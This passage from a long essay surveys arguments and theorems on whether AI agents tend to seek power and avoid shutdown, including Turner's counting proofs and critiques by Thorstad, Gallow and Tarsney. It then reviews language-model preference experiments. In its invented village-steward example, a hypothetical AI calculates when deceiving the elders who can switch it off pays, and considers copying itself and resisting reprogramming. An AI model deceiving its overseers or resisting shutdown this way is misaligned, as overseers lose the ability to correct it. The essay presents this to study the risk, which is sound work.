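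Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutting down, the agent gets the same reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent in the lower state on the right can compare two states and settle in the better one. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so this state has a power of 2/3. On the left, the agent can visit the upper state only every other step, so the lower state has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. The agent does better in the rooms because it has a choice there, and the calculation doesn't assume that the agent wants to exist.

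These figures depend on which goals are averaged. If we considered only a goal that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that holds for any starting set of rewards. They consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states.

In the simplest case, one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, which gives eight arrangements. The agent should go left if the reward is in one of the three states on the left, and right if it is in one of the three on the right. If the reward is in the starting state, the agent's choice makes no difference. Entering a room is therefore the best choice in six of the eight arrangements, and shutting down is best in one.

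Thorstad works through a less tidy case. The shutdown state has a reward of 3, the upper and lower states on the left have 2 each, those on the right have 1 each, and the other three states have 0. This agent should shut itself down, because it then gets 3 at every step. But if the shutdown state swaps rewards with a state worth 1, the agent should go right and stay there, and if the shutdown state swaps with a state worth 2, a patient agent should go left. Shutting down is strictly best for a very patient agent in only about 19% of all the rearrangements of these eight numbers.

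### How the proof counts goals

The proof pairs rearrangements of the rewards. If a rearrangement makes going left better than going right, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand one. Different rearrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour going right as favour going left.

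Sometimes going right is better both before and after the swap. Suppose the upper state on the left has a reward of 1, the upper state on the right has 0.8, and all the others have 0. On the left, a patient agent can collect the reward only every other step, for an average of 0.5. On the right it can average 0.8, so it goes right. After the swap, it can average 0.4 on the left or 1 on the right, so it goes right again.

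When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" rearrangements, they mean only that at least as many rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other. The two counts can be equal, as they are with a single reward of 1, where three arrangements favour each room. The count against shutting down is usually more lopsided, because an agent that stays on may have many places to go. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of endings by turning away and only one by carrying on.

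Keeping options open can be harmless. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it, for example, will tend not to break the vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage. The state with more power is also not always the best one to go to. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of goals and a detour for the rest.

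Turner and colleagues caution that real agents rarely act optimally or see the whole state of the world, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The limitation that matters for the dependence claim is that an optimal policy is by definition a maximizer's policy. A relational critic could accept the whole proof and say that it only describes what a maximizer would do, when the critic disputes that model of agency.

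### A minimizer that stays alive

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. In one example, Pac-Man is either killed by a ghost or escapes and ends up with an apple or a cherry. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the apple and the cherry. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways. The table shows which set each kind of agent favours.

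| Apple | Cherry | Death | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | B | A | B |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | B | B | Even |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | B | A | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | A | B | Even |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | B | B | Even |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | A | B | Even |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases. The minimizer, which always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, also survives in four, although not the same four. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3. It always survives in the two cases where death has a utility of 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet that threshold, so it has an even chance of dying.

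According to the paper's caption, two-thirds of the rearrangements favour B under every rule, but in the paper's figures for the satisficer, one-third favour B and the rest favour neither option. The theorem still holds, because no rearrangement makes the satisficer favour death.

All three agents look only at the utilities and ignore which outcome they belong to. Over the six cases, each outcome has each utility twice, so each agent chooses each outcome a third of the time on average. B contains two of the three outcomes, so each agent chooses B two-thirds of the time. This includes the satisficer, which is certain to choose B in two cases and has an even chance of choosing it in the other four. An agent that ignored utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would survive just as often. The result depends on B containing more outcomes, and maximizing doesn't affect it.

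Choosing an outcome at random and then pursuing it is different from moving at random. A Pac-Man who moved at random would soon run into a ghost. The agent needs enough skill to bring about the outcome it has chosen, as Bostrom's account of intelligence also requires.

### Retargetability

These agents share a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. A decision rule has a setting, such as a utility function, that determines what it chooses. The rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its setting makes it choose A, a certain swap within the setting makes it choose B instead. For the maximizer, one such swap exchanges the utilities of death and the apple, and another exchanges those of death and the cherry. The two swaps never lead to the same setting, so for every rearrangement that makes the maximizer choose death, at least two make it choose survival. If there are n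 such swaps, at least n times as many rearrangements make the rule choose B as make it choose A.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided B contains n copies of A. The theorem covers an agent that usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes, and one that samples a few options at random and takes the best.

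A retargetable rule doesn't need utilities. In another example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. A "stubborn" rule that chooses death whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Complete preferences aren't necessary either. Suppose a machine serves two families that rank the three outcomes differently, and it picks at random among the outcomes that no other outcome beats in both rankings. Where the families disagree about two outcomes, the machine has no preference between them. But its choice still depends only on where the outcomes fall in the rankings. If death and the apple trade places in both rankings, their chances of being picked trade places too. Across all rearrangements of the three outcomes, the machine survives two-thirds of the time on average.

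This is strong evidence against the part of the dependence claim that concerns the axioms. A critic who rejects maximizing, or who thinks some goods can't be ranked, still has to answer the counting argument. The argument is also relevant to Roff's suggestion that machines should be able to recognize when they have had enough reward. A satisficer of this kind accepts death more readily than a maximizer in some cases, but it never prefers death, and on average it survives as often as a maximizer does.

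Turner and Tadepalli also argue that more capable systems will be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning program, couldn't get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. Suppose a better program can reach both the key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. If the key is worth more, the program stays in the first room, and if we swap the two values, it leaves to fetch the sword.

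They admit that extending the result to future machines is speculative, but it gives some support to the idea that convergence comes with capability, because a useful general system is one that people can direct to many tasks.

### Goals that training leaves open

The theorems count goals produced by shuffling rewards, whereas developers train a system on examples of what they want. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that many of the counted goals remain possible after this training, though one might expect it to rule out most of them.

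Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent whose goal was the coin and an agent whose goal was the end of the level would have earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin. They use the term "training-compatible goals" for all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

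They then imagine that this agent reaches a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. It met none of the states ahead of it during training, so rearranging their rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. Suppose the agent could keep returning to n of these states. If shutting down is the best choice under one goal, its reward must be higher than any of theirs. Swapping it with one of them makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. At least n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% if there are nine such states.

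The proof assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent gives enough weight to the future. It also assumes that nothing the agent can reach from the new situation came up in training, which would be false of a machine that had often practised being switched off. Training must also be equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals for the 90% to be the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among the simplifications they would like others to relax. Since rewards can take infinitely many values, it isn't clear what "equally likely" means here. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests limiting the size of the rewards and rounding them, which leaves a finite set of goals to count.

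### Taking resources from a region nobody values

Before any of these theorems appeared, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked on the mathematics of convergence in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function that sums the value it places on each region's final state. Acting in a region can use up or produce resources. They ask what happens in a region whose state the agent doesn't care about.

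Suppose the agent can get more resources out of this region than it puts in, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

They illustrate this with a universe made of 0s and 1s, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn (destroy) a digit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to flip another digit from 0 to 1. If the other regions contain enough 0s, the agent burns every digit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. If it does care about that region, it turns digits into 1s and burns what it has no other use for. Either way, people who lived there and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be unlikely to keep it. The agent would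 trade with them only if trade brought in more resources than force.

This argument depends much more on maximizing than the argument about survival does. The agent burns the region for the last few digits because it keeps going while any improvement is possible. A satisficer that took the first good-enough plan it found might leave the region alone, but one that chose at random among all good-enough plans might still burn it if most of those plans involved doing so.

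### What the theorems still assume

All these models have the same fixed boundary between agent and environment as Legg and Hutter's, and treat other people as part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves call this separation standard but unsatisfactory. It gives the agent a special place in the laws of physics, and they can represent its death only crudely, for instance by adding a rule that its actions stop having effects.

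This boundary affects the count, and relational critics such as Ramose, or Lewis and colleagues, would contest it. In the two-room example, shutdown is a dead end because nothing happens afterwards. But if villagers switch off a robot and continue its work themselves, many futures are still possible, and whether the robot's goal suffers depends on which one the villagers choose.

The theorems also assume that the agent chooses based on outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player can begin with any of five moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a version in which every move except climbing down leads to death. An agent that chooses among final outcomes will tend to climb down, because that move leads to far more of them. But if the agent chooses among the moves themselves, without regard to where they lead, it will tend to pick one of the four fatal ones.

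Many relational critics would contest this assumption too, because an agent that honours a relationship cares about what it does to other people as well as the results. A rule that gives one outcome special treatment can even reverse the count. Suppose the satisficer faces being switched off instead of being killed by a ghost. It accepts being switched off whenever that outcome has a utility of at least 3, and considers the other outcomes only if it doesn't. Over the same six rearrangements, it now accepts being switched off in four. It still has a utility function, but it no longer treats being switched off in the same way as the other outcomes.

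*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points to a narrower assumption about goals, that the agent pursues, or learned in training to pursue, the largest discounted total of rewards received at separate moments. That would leave out many promises, like the earlier one to deliver a parcel. The paper fairly describes the theorems by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and Kramar. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state, and Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a whole history, which could include whether the agent kept its word.

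Retargetability also assumes that the agent's goal could have been different while everything else about the agent stayed the same. On Menkiti's account, this would be a strange thing to say about a person, because someone becomes a person by taking on particular obligations in a particular community. The objection is weaker for machines, because a company that sells a general assistant designs it so that customers can give it any task. The assumption may be true of such a machine because engineers have made it true, as Naudé suggested of *homo economicus*.

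Finally, the theorems count goals by rearranging rewards among outcomes, and they give every rearrangement the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. Swapping rewards can turn a robot that values reconciling families into one that values standing in a particular cupboard, and few people would build the second robot. A relational critic could add that a machine brought up among people, and corrected by them, is much more likely to end up with some goals than with others. Philosophers such as Thorstad make a version of this objection without relying on a relational view of the person.

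## How far the theorems reach, and what changes when the agent is relational

The theorems are about counts of possible goals, whereas warnings about dangerous AI are about what actual machines will do. Several philosophers have examined this difference. Few of them discuss relational ethics, but their objections, and the replies to them, apply as much to a machine devoted to its community as to one devoted to making paperclips.

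### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue, and adds that machines threaten humanity only if they pursue power so far that success would permanently take control away from people. Most people want a salary, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing. An argument that machines would want resources therefore doesn't show that they would seek that much power.

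Thorstad argues that the theorems about shutdown do not supply this further step. They help explain why people might fail to stop a machine that was already seeking control over them, but not why it would seek control. Power in the theorems is only the ability to achieve goals, and a machine that wanted to save whales could have a great deal of it.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues more directly from survival to control. People who can switch off or reprogram a machine are a constant risk to its goals, so almost any lasting goal gives the machine a reason to make them less likely to use that ability. It could do this without hurting them, by persuading them or by becoming so useful that they keep the switch but never press it. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive but can't predict what the machine will do, because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

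Defenders of the wider argument often add that training will give machines the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals are not enough for a catastrophe. A machine that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not worrying. A catastrophe requires a machine whose goals give far too little weight to people keeping control, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs their loss of control.

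Training has gone wrong in real cases. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such failures mostly come from simple programs and crude rewards, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when somebody described one, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would act in the middle of a long task.

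### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad also attacks the counting itself, using a variation on Turner and colleagues' example of two rooms and a shutdown state. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland.

If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Suppose the example has 107 states, 100 of them in Dreamland, and that one of the 107 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Dreamland is then the best destination in 100 of the 107 possible arrangements, and one of the two rooms is best in only six.

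Defenders could accept this result, but then telling machines about Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. They could instead say that a clever machine would notice how alike the dream states are and treat Dreamland much like shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument, because the number of states no longer indicates how attractive a destination is.

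One possible reply is to count only outcomes that differ in ways that might be relevant to a goal. A hundred ways of counting sheep would then matter little more than one shutdown state, while the outside world would still offer many different outcomes. This reply saves the conclusion by assuming that the machine's goal concerns the outside world. The assumption is plausible, since few people would buy a machine whose goal concerned only its own internal states, but it comes from what people want machines for and is not part of the theorem.

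Thorstad's other objection is that we can infer little about any given agent from facts about rearranged goals. He imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with these two values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, he would choose a crime under most rearrangements of his values, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. A machine that learns from good though imperfect examples might likewise accept shutdown without this being luck.

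Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents partly answers this, because it rearranges only the rewards that training left open. But a person who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't need a separate lesson to know not to rob old men. We can't determine how far machines extend their lessons in this way by counting goals, because it depends on training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from recent philosophical critiques, holding that they do not remove the safety concern but do "change the empirical burden".

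### What random desires predict

J. Dmitri Gallow (2023), in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. He supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent called Sia wants, and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Given any two courses of action in a one-off decision, her desires are then equally likely to favour either. If she has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, and if she has four, at least 12.5%.

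Gallow then looks for kinds of choice that Sia tends to favour when her desires are random, and finds three. One is that she leans towards options that leave less to chance. She tends to rank a gamble over many outcomes near the middle, while a certain outcome is more often her best option, and also more often her worst.

She also leans towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them so that she will choose B. Keeping them gives her the better of two results, while changing them gives her only one. If each of the three results is equally likely to be the best, there is a two-in-three chance that keeping her desires is the better choice.

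Finally, Sia leans towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of ten days and ends when she takes one. Nine of the ten plans for winning a prize start with waiting on the first day, so she will probably wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, and uses Russian roulette to show why keeping choices open is different from staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull a trigger that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve pulling the trigger, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to pull it than to take the safe option. Gallow also suggests that wiping out humanity might leave her with fewer decisions to make, because other people keep forcing new ones on us.

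A reader of the draft objected that an agent with many steps ahead of it would usually do best to gain technology and resources first and use them later. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases. More plans may follow from gaining power early, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias was stronger. The reader then proposed a case designed to remove both. In a fully predictable world, an agent can make a million small changes, or spend its first step on better technology and make every later change ten times larger, with the same number of options at each step either way. If we compare one plan of each kind, either may be equally likely to be better, yet the best plan overall may nearly always start with the technology.

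Much of this disagreement seems to depend on Gallow's assumption that we can't infer how much Sia likes one outcome from how much she likes another. Real goals are rarely like that. Someone who wants a warm house will be nearly as happy at 20 degrees as at 21. If similar outcomes have similar value, bigger changes let an agent reach outcomes that really differ, and the best of these is likely to be better than the best it could reach through small changes. The same assumption explains why few agents would be tempted by Dreamland.

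In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends more of the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different final outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an expected-utility maximizer with random goals is more likely to choose it, and may take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can act or can do nothing, with much the same results as if it were dead.

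The results would differ on Gallow's approach, because Sia might care whether she is alive, or resent having to sit still. As in Machina's example of the mother with one sweet, the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Tarsney's coarser description seems better for most of the machines people are likely to want, because their goals concern something other than themselves. For example, a program whose only goal is to grow seedlings has no preference about whether it is running when they flower.

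Tarsney also proves a limit. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the best expected utility two agents could get from each position.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
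|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes (1 each), hates the fourth (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (1), hates the other three (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which position an agent will seek unless we know how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best one. No ranking of positions by power avoids this problem, so we often can't use convergence to predict how an agent will choose between different kinds of advantage.

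The exception is an agent close to absolute power. No maximizer could do better than being able to bring about any outcome it liked, so nearly all of them would find such power tempting. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about a machine with a good chance of near-total control than about one surrounded by rivals, for which a bid for power would be risky and take a lot of resources.

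His account allows for power that takes nothing from anybody. Suppose a group of friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. Relational critics could welcome this example, though it works only because everyone is ready to give way. If the friends insist on different toppings, one person's power limits another's.

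### Whether a cleverer machine would question its goal

Gallow's random draw assumes that intelligence places no limits on what an agent wants. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". A machine that escapes human control must have general intelligence, the broad kind people have. The claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal is true only of instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

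People can step back from a task and ask what it is for. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program that realises it can't win if it is switched off, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They ask why a program that can look that far beyond the board would never notice that some things matter more than Go.

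Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could understand that killing people causes suffering and still care only about Go. If it considered whether to adopt a better goal, it would have to judge by the goal it already had, and a new goal would usually mean fewer wins.

An agent would sometimes agree to change its goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would agree to become a conservationist if a stronger machine threatened to destroy it and its paperclips, and promised a huge number of paperclips for agreeing. Häggström also allows that morality might change the program's goal, but only if three disputed claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts this, but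 admits that his case for stable goals partly assumes what it is meant to prove.

Relational critics who say that real intelligence includes an ethical purpose need something like the last of these claims, that understanding a relationship moves one to respect it. Con artists are evidence against this claim, at least for people, since they often understand trust very well. Müller and Cannon still expect that a purely instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their question of how a game program could think beyond its board has less force against agents built on language models, which take an objective in ordinary words and plan how to carry it out in the world.

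### Bricks, beams and staying on

Convergence also finds support in Aristotle, who wrote long before utility functions existed. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts from his remark that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. The bricks are needed because a builder has chosen to build a house, not because anything in a brick aims at one. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity.

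Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact whose ends come from the people who train and use it. If they give it a long task where resources are scarce, staying switched on and getting resources may become necessary to the task even though nobody asked for either. Other behaviour of this kind may arise by accident, as when someone goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet a man who owes him money. Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features of complex artefacts, and that engineers and regulators should manage them instead of hoping to remove them like bugs.

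This argument needs neither the expected-utility axioms nor an agent that fears death, so it counts against the dependence claim. It is also narrower than it looks, because staying on is useful for most tasks but necessary only where nobody else could finish the work. That necessity depends on the goal and the time allowed for it, so changing either can sometimes remove it. One of Fourie's own suggestions, that systems should plan over shorter periods, works this way, since a machine that plans only as far as this evening has little reason to avoid being switched off tomorrow.

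### A steward for a village

In this invented example, a village of 1,000 people has a steward, an AI system that mediates quarrels and shares out irrigation water. Its goal is a harmonious community. Four elders can switch it off and are considering doing so. The steward expects that if it stays on, it will save 30 friendships over the next ten years.

Suppose first that the steward promotes harmony and counts each broken relationship as a loss of 1. It could keep the four elders from switching it off by hiding its mistakes, but that would ruin its relationship with all of them. The steward gains 30 and loses 4, so it deceives them, even though nothing in its goal is selfish.

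Clark explains why a kind goal offers so little protection here. A machine that cares about people's welfare has a strong reason not to destroy them, but only a few people control the switch, so harming them weighs little against a benefit spread over everyone. If the whole village had to vote, and deceiving the voters would ruin 1,000 relationships, the steward would accept the result. It would also accept shutdown if a human mediator could save 28 of the 30 friendships, since staying on would then save only two more.

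The danger of discovery matters too. Suppose that if the elders found out, they would switch the steward off and the scandal would break 60 more friendships. If p is the probability that the deception works, the steward's expected gain is

30p − 60(1 − p) − 4 = 90p − 64.

This is positive only if p is above about 71%, so a steward would be honest if clumsy but not if skilful. That fits Tarsney's view that convergence matters most for agents likely to succeed.

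The same steward has a reason to keep gathering water, data and computing power as long as more of them would add to harmony. It also has a reason to overrule a family whose stubbornness prolongs a feud. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, because a steward that cares about the villagers' relationships could be willing to deceive four elders and still be far from willing to enslave the village.

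Now suppose the steward honours harmony as a side constraint. It must not deceive or threaten people, or take what they have not agreed to give. It still thinks its work is valuable, so it argues openly for staying on, but if the elders are not persuaded, it lets them switch it off. It can ask for more water or computing power but can't seize them.

This constraint blocks the worst means but perhaps not others. If the steward settles every quarrel well, young people may never learn to settle one themselves. After twenty years the elders would still have a switch, but they would be afraid to use it. The steward would have gained great power without lying to or threatening anyone. Metz's version of honouring, unlike a bare list of forbidden acts, would require the steward to train human mediators, because it includes a duty to help people relate to one another.

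In the remaining design, the steward promotes harmony as before but gives its own survival a value of 0. Staying on by deceiving the elders is then worth 30 − 4 + 0 = 26, the same as for the first steward, which didn't value survival for its own sake either. Even if the steward had a mild wish to stop existing, worth 5, staying on would still bring a net gain of 21. The argument that an agent without a self has nothing to protect therefore fails here, because the steward still has its work to protect.

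Such a steward would gladly let an equally good successor replace it. It might also start a copy of itself before the elders could switch it off. If they tried to reprogram it to maximize crop sales, it would have a reason to resist, because a steward with a new goal would no longer work for harmony. Gallow found the same kind of reason in agents with random desires.

| Steward | Resists shutdown? | Gathers resources? | Overrides people? |
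|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes harmony | Yes, if it expects more harmony | Yes, while more would help | Yes, if the gain is large enough |
| Honours harmony | Only by honest argument | Only with consent | No, though people may come to depend on it |
| Promotes harmony, gives its own survival no value | Yes, unless an equal could replace it | Yes, while more would help | Yes, if the gain is large enough |

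A relational goal therefore leaves the pressure in place, and a relational constraint limits what the steward may do in response. Designers could remove the pressure only by stopping the steward from preferring futures in which it stays on. Thornley's proposed preference gaps are one way to attempt this, and Clark accepts that the argument about the switch does not apply to an agent with such gaps.

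### What training would have to teach

The steward that honours harmony looks the safest of the three, provided training produces it. Its trainers would have to reward harmony itself rather than signs of it. If they measured harmony by counting complaints, for instance, the steward could score well by making people afraid to complain, much as the tomato program scored well by blocking its own view.

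The trainers would also need examples in which a lie would have led to more harmony, and would have to penalise the steward for lying. In ordinary village life honesty usually helps, so a steward that honours harmony and one that promotes it might behave identically for years and earn the same reward. Training on shutdown has the same difficulty. A steward that respects the elders' decision looks just like one that has not yet found a way to evade it, unless the trainers include cases in which the steward believes it could resist and get away with it.

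The constraint would then have to last. If the village later rewarded the steward only for the number of quarrels it settled, every honest refusal would reduce its reward, and further training could gradually remove the constraint.

Thorstad's case for optimism has some force here, because a system that has learned from a vast range of human writing is unlikely to mistake silence caused by fear for peace. But Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon implies that training must also make the steward act on that knowledge.

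Designers could rely less on the constraint by building a steward that is unsure what harmony requires and treats the elders' judgement as evidence. Clark excludes such agents from the argument because they can prefer to defer. Suppose the elders' decision to shut the steward down leads it to conclude that its mediation has a 70% chance of breaking 40 friendships and a 30% chance of saving 30. Staying on is then worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 40 = −19, so the steward has no reason to resist.

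This is close to the relational idea that other people can know things about us that we can't see for ourselves. It works only if the elders are usually right, the steward knows roughly how often they are, and training leaves the steward open to correction. If training made the steward so confident that the elders' decision raised its estimate of the chance of harm to only 20%, staying on would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 40 = 16, and deceiving four elders would again seem worthwhile.

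## Tests on language models

Nobody has built the village steward, but researchers have tested the kind of language model that engineers might use to build one. They have studied whether these models resemble expected-utility agents and whether they try to keep themselves running or gain influence without being asked.

### Fitting a utility function to a model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. The 500 events included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions with the options in both orders and counted how often each model chose each event.

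They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these choices. Because a model's answers vary, they gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the calculation, a single ranking describes the model's preferences well.

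These predictions were more accurate for more capable models, whose preferences also contained fewer cycles. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Training may partly explain these results, since developers usually train models on people's preferences. Smart and colleagues trace this practice to economic theories of choice.

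The results on time fit the theory less well. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to five years. The value it put on money fell steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones, a pattern common in people that economists call hyperbolic discounting. An agent that discounts this way may prefer $1,200 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but a year later prefer the $1,000 immediately. It then has the same problem as the robot whose penalties depended on which day was "today". More capable models fitted the hyperbolic pattern better, so they came closer to this human inconsistency.

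### Changing the question

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference, so the method partly imposes completeness. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To test how much the response format matters, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. The forced answers may reflect a slight leaning, but they are a poor guide to what the model would do if it could decline to choose.

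Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had found that rankings stayed stable when they changed the wording, spelling or labels, but they averaged over both orders of the options and ran these checks on only two models.

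Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. They took 100 of the statements about events and had a model write six variants of each, three worse and three better, to form a ladder of seven steps from worst to best. They then compared every step with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that statement to the same alternative. So the model should never choose the ladder's statement less often at one step than at the step below it.

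Across 16 models and settings, the rate never fell in an average of 59.5% of these comparisons. This is far better than chance, since only one of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven different rates never falls. A single small dip counts as a failure, and most of the curves that failed still rose overall. When the models compared the steps directly, they put them in the right order about 97% of the time, so they could usually tell which version was better but still did not choose consistently.

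Larger models were not always more consistent. The table shows the share of comparisons that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, and it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1%. But the score of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

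Ajavi and colleagues interpret the dips as incoherence, but some of them may be preferential gaps. Thornley's test for a gap also works by improving one option slightly. Someone who has no view on whether religious freedom matters more than a new hospital may still have no view after the freedom is expanded slightly. If they have to choose, they may choose one option at one step and the other at the next. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on the survival of people and other species, as one would expect if they had gaps. A "no preference" option like the one Khan and colleagues offered would help to distinguish gaps from incoherence.

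In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models from ten developers choose between two questions to answer, or two work tasks, and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, first or second. With those models excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter could easily be chance. Part of the apparent growth in coherence with capability therefore comes from weak models that answer by position.

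*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) fits utility functions to models' decisions about contracts. Every function it reports rises with the model's profit, which shows only that the models prefer more money to less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model and the subject, and don't establish that a model has a stable utility function.

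### Rankings that do not motivate

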